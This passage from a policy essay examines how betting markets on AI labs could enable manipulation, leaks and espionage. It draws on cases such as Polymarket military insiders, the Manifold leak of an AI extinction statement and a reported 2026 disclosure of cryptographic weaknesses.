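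In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds, so pushing the price for ten seconds now affects the settlement about a sixth as much as before. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that met the researchers' test for manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the next 79 days the same wallets made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen these wallets for their profits, but the suspicious bursts of Bitcoin trading largely disappeared too.

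An exchange could apply the same idea to launches. A contract could pay $1 if the model comes out on 1 December and one cent less for each day after that. Someone with 50,000 of these contracts would gain or lose only $500 from a one-day delay, whereas with the ordinary contract, a delay from 31 December to 1 January could be worth $50,000. This doesn't work for incidents, because a model either broke into another company's computers or didn't. An exchange could refuse to list contracts on incidents, as Macey and Enriques would probably prefer.

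Hanson and his colleague Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make prices more accurate, because they attract better-informed traders who profit by trading against them. The argument applies to manipulators who push a price away from the truth. An engineer who bets on a delay and then delays the launch makes the bet come true, so the better-informed traders lose.

Employees' shares offer some protection. If an engineer owns $5 million of a lab's stock and a late launch lowers its price by 1%, the engineer loses $50,000, more than the bet would earn. Contractors and people about to leave may have much less to lose.

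Rewards for whistleblowers create a milder version of the problem. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, so an employee might wait for a fraud to grow before reporting it. But the SEC can reduce an award if the employee delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct, and it can question the employee before paying. A duty to publish may tempt managers to hide incidents, but it gives no one a financial reason to cause them.

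### What an enemy can learn from a bet

Foreign governments can watch public betting markets too. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), by the nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), examines this danger on Polymarket. ACDC collected 78,496 longshot bets, which it defined as stakes of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, from 12,355 wallets. It then picked out 556 wallets that bet on only one or two kinds of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. ACDC called these wallets Orcas and considers them the most likely to be insiders. Of the 556, 152 were active in military markets and together won more than $8 million.

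ACDC found that more than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the 152 military wallets won 97.2% of their bets on average. That rate is high partly because ACDC selected the wallets in part for winning.

An earlier ACDC analysis avoids this problem by counting the losers too. Schneier (2026), in *Insider Betting on Polymarket*, reports its finding that longshots (bets at 35 cents or less) won about 52% of the time in markets on military action, compared with 25% in political markets and 14% on the whole site. If prices were accurate, longshots would win at most 35% of the time, so those on military action did much better than their prices implied. The winners needn't all have been insiders, and a few surprises could explain many of the wins, since everyone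 who bet on the same air strike won together.

In the markets around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, ACDC found that Orcas bet first and that large traders and automated accounts followed. Landymore describes copycat bets of $200,000 and $100,000 after one Orca had bet on American military action hours before the bombing. The followers may have been reacting to other news, but if they could recognize an insider's bet, an intelligence agency could too. Mitts and Ofir describe an account that made its first trade 71 minutes before news of the February strike broke, and an hour's warning is enough to send people to a shelter. The price at the time of that trade implied a 17% chance of a strike by the end of the month.

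A bet too vague to inform the public may still help an enemy, though supporters of tradable disclosure could argue otherwise from the evidence that prices often reveal little. An intelligence agency can combine a suspicious bet with radar and intercepted messages, and can assign staff to study individual wallets. It may also find a weak warning useful, because little is lost if air-defense crews spend a night on alert for a false alarm.

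A foreign government seeking information from an AI lab could secretly sponsor a contract rather than wait for someone else to list a useful one. With the $10,000 subsidy parameter from the earlier examples and a starting price of $0.10, a contract on whether the lab's next model uses a particular training method would cost the sponsor at most about $23,000. An employee who bet on it might not realize who was paying for the answer. An agency that traced an illegal bet to an employee could also threaten to expose them unless they provided more information. No such case appears to be public, though many spies began by doing someone a smaller favor.

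The Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants to ban the riskiest markets outright, because investigations can take months while other traders copy suspicious bets in real time. It acknowledges that the public records an enemy might use also help researchers and journalists find suspected insiders.

### The weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They didn't name the affected methods or say how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

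A bet could have revealed some of this. Suppose an exchange had listed a separate contract for each widely used encryption method, paying $1 if someone announced a serious weakness in it by the end of the year. An employee's purchase would have pointed to the method that had failed, and its timing would have suggested when the lab found out. A competitor or hostile government could then have set a strong model to work on that method, and knowing that there was a weakness to find would have changed how mathematicians searched for it.

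In a very large market, an employee could also have profited without informing anyone. Bitcoin fell as much as 14% on 3 December, after US security agencies warned about encryption, according to Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears*. Someone who had bet $1 million on a fall could have made up to $140,000. People trade billions of dollars' worth of Bitcoin on an ordinary day, so a bet of that size would hardly have moved the price, and the public would have learned nothing from it.

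Official disclosure also caused problems that week. On Monday Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards, but independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to encryption, but the same day it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. The warning also gave attackers a reason to start looking for weaknesses.

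So the security risk applies to any way of getting such a secret out, but some ways allow more control over the details. The labs and officials could discuss what to leave out and correct a misunderstanding afterwards, which an anonymous trader can't easily do. A confidential report to a regulator reveals less to the public than a warning does, but it still creates another copy of the secret for someone to steal. If the law made every lab file such reports with one agency, that agency would be an attractive target.

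Secrecy also harms defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI know what is wrong, yet they expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards only in the first half of 2027. A hospital or bank with an older system may need longer, and would have benefited from an earlier warning. Outsiders also have to trust the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, because the evidence for it is part of what the companies withheld.

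### The leak of the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 20 May, ten days before the statement came out, someone who knew about it opened three markets on Manifold, a play-money betting site, on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

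The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no inside information quickly pushed it down to 10%. Then insiders began to buy. One had seen the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two other people, who also bet heavily. The Center asked the person who had opened the markets to delete them, but Manifold wouldn't delete them because it had no policy of removing markets to protect secrets. The creator then hid some comments and made the market harder to find, which made other users more curious.

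Several outsiders worked out at least a week in advance that a statement was coming, but others were misled. One of the site's best traders was 95% sure that insiders were betting. But the insiders had spread their money across the three deadlines, so the trader concluded that the date was uncertain. The day before publication, this trader put the chance of a statement by the end of May at 55%, and then lost money on a bet against it.

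The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that an early leak might have left the organization without a press release ready, so the public would have understood the issue less well. Manifold later apologized for any stress it had caused. In the debate that followed, some users were impressed that a market could reveal so much, while others saw little value in learning of a statement a few days early. One critic warned that people whose information is leaked will share less next time, which makes cooperation harder for everyone.

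There is no public evidence that the Center shared less afterwards. It could not have cut back much anyway, since people have to hear about a statement before they can sign it. A lab could restrict information more easily, and the harm might be serious. Suppose that each employee who sees a test result has a 5% chance of spotting a hidden flaw and a 0.5% chance of leaking the result. If 100 people see it, somebody will almost certainly notice the flaw, and the chance of a leak is 39%. Now suppose that legal betting doubles each person's chance of leaking. To keep the overall risk at 39%, the lab can show the result to only 50 people, and the chance that nobody notices the flaw rises from less than 1% to about 8%.

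Real employees don't act independently, and nobody knows the true percentages. Labs also have other reasons for secrecy, such as competitors and spies, so betting might change less than this example suggests. OpenAI, for instance, dismissed three safety researchers over its information-handling rules in cases that didn't involve betting markets.

Whistleblower protections and disclosure laws can also make managers more secretive, but these rules cover a narrower range of facts. A lab that behaves well has little to fear from an employee who is allowed to report only danger or lawbreaking. If employees could bet on anything, the lab would also have to guard harmless facts, such as launch dates and the names of new products, even though its staff need many of those facts to do their jobs.

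### Betting first and reporting later

An employee who finds a serious fault and wants to bet on it has a reason to wait before telling anyone. Like the insider in Kyle's model, they need time to buy, and the contracts get more expensive once other people know. On Manifold, where insiders could gain only play money and a place on a leaderboard, some of them agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. Insiders also helped fill the comments with jokes, and some users came to believe the whole market was a prank.

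The bet also affects whom the employee tells. Raising the problem privately with a manager who fixes it might earn the employee nothing, while sending the logs to a newspaper could win the bet. An employee who had bet against disclosure would profit most by telling no one.

It is less clear how often people would bet on a danger they would otherwise have reported. Research on whistleblower rewards found that money can weaken some people's sense of duty but usually increases reporting. Those rewards were for reporting, though, while a bet pays people whether or not they report anything.

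Supporters can reply that trading profits sometimes pay for a disclosure that nobody else would fund. In 2016 a small security company called MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec took its findings first to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, rather than to the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and then published a report, and MedSec's payment depended partly on how well the bet did. St. Jude denied the claims, and researchers at the University of Michigan questioned some of the evidence. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that hackers could exploit weaknesses in the company's home transmitters, and St. Jude released a fix.

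The case supports both sides. The profit helped pay for skilled work that exposed a real danger, but patients learned of the problem before the manufacturer had a repair ready. MedSec and Muddy Waters had to persuade investors, so they published their reasons under their own names, whereas an anonymous bettor on Polymarket doesn't have to explain anything. MedSec's researchers also weren't St. Jude employees, so they had no manager to warn and no employer's secrets to protect.

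A rule could require employees to report a danger to a regulator before betting on it. But the report is the useful part, and the regulator could pay employees for it directly.

### Who collects the money

An insider's profit from a secret depends on how much they can bet. A contractor who spent $500 on contracts priced at $0.10 could collect $5,000. A senior researcher who spent $50,000 could collect $500,000 if enough people took the other side. Critics therefore expect insider betting to move money from ordinary traders to people who already hold valuable equity in a lab.

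However, the richest employees may not be the most eager to bet. They would risk a large salary and unvested shares, and the incident they bet on might make those shares worth less. If contractors, junior staff and employees' friends do most of the betting, the gains will be spread more fairly, but the market price will reflect launch dates and office gossip more than the secrets that only senior researchers know.

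Much of the profit may go to people with no connection to the lab. The average Orca made a return of 132%, while the average large trader and the average automated account lost money. But ACDC found that in the markets around major military events, these last two groups together took most of the profits, because some of them bet so much. If an engineer bet $5,000 and a trading firm copied the bet with $200,000, the firm would collect most of the winnings, although the engineer had taken the legal risk. This weakens Manne's argument that trading is a good way to reward the person who produced the information.

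A sponsor who covered ordinary traders' losses would be paying trading firms as well as insiders. Whistleblower awards can also make well-paid people richer, but companies that broke the law pay for them, and mandated disclosure rewards nobody.
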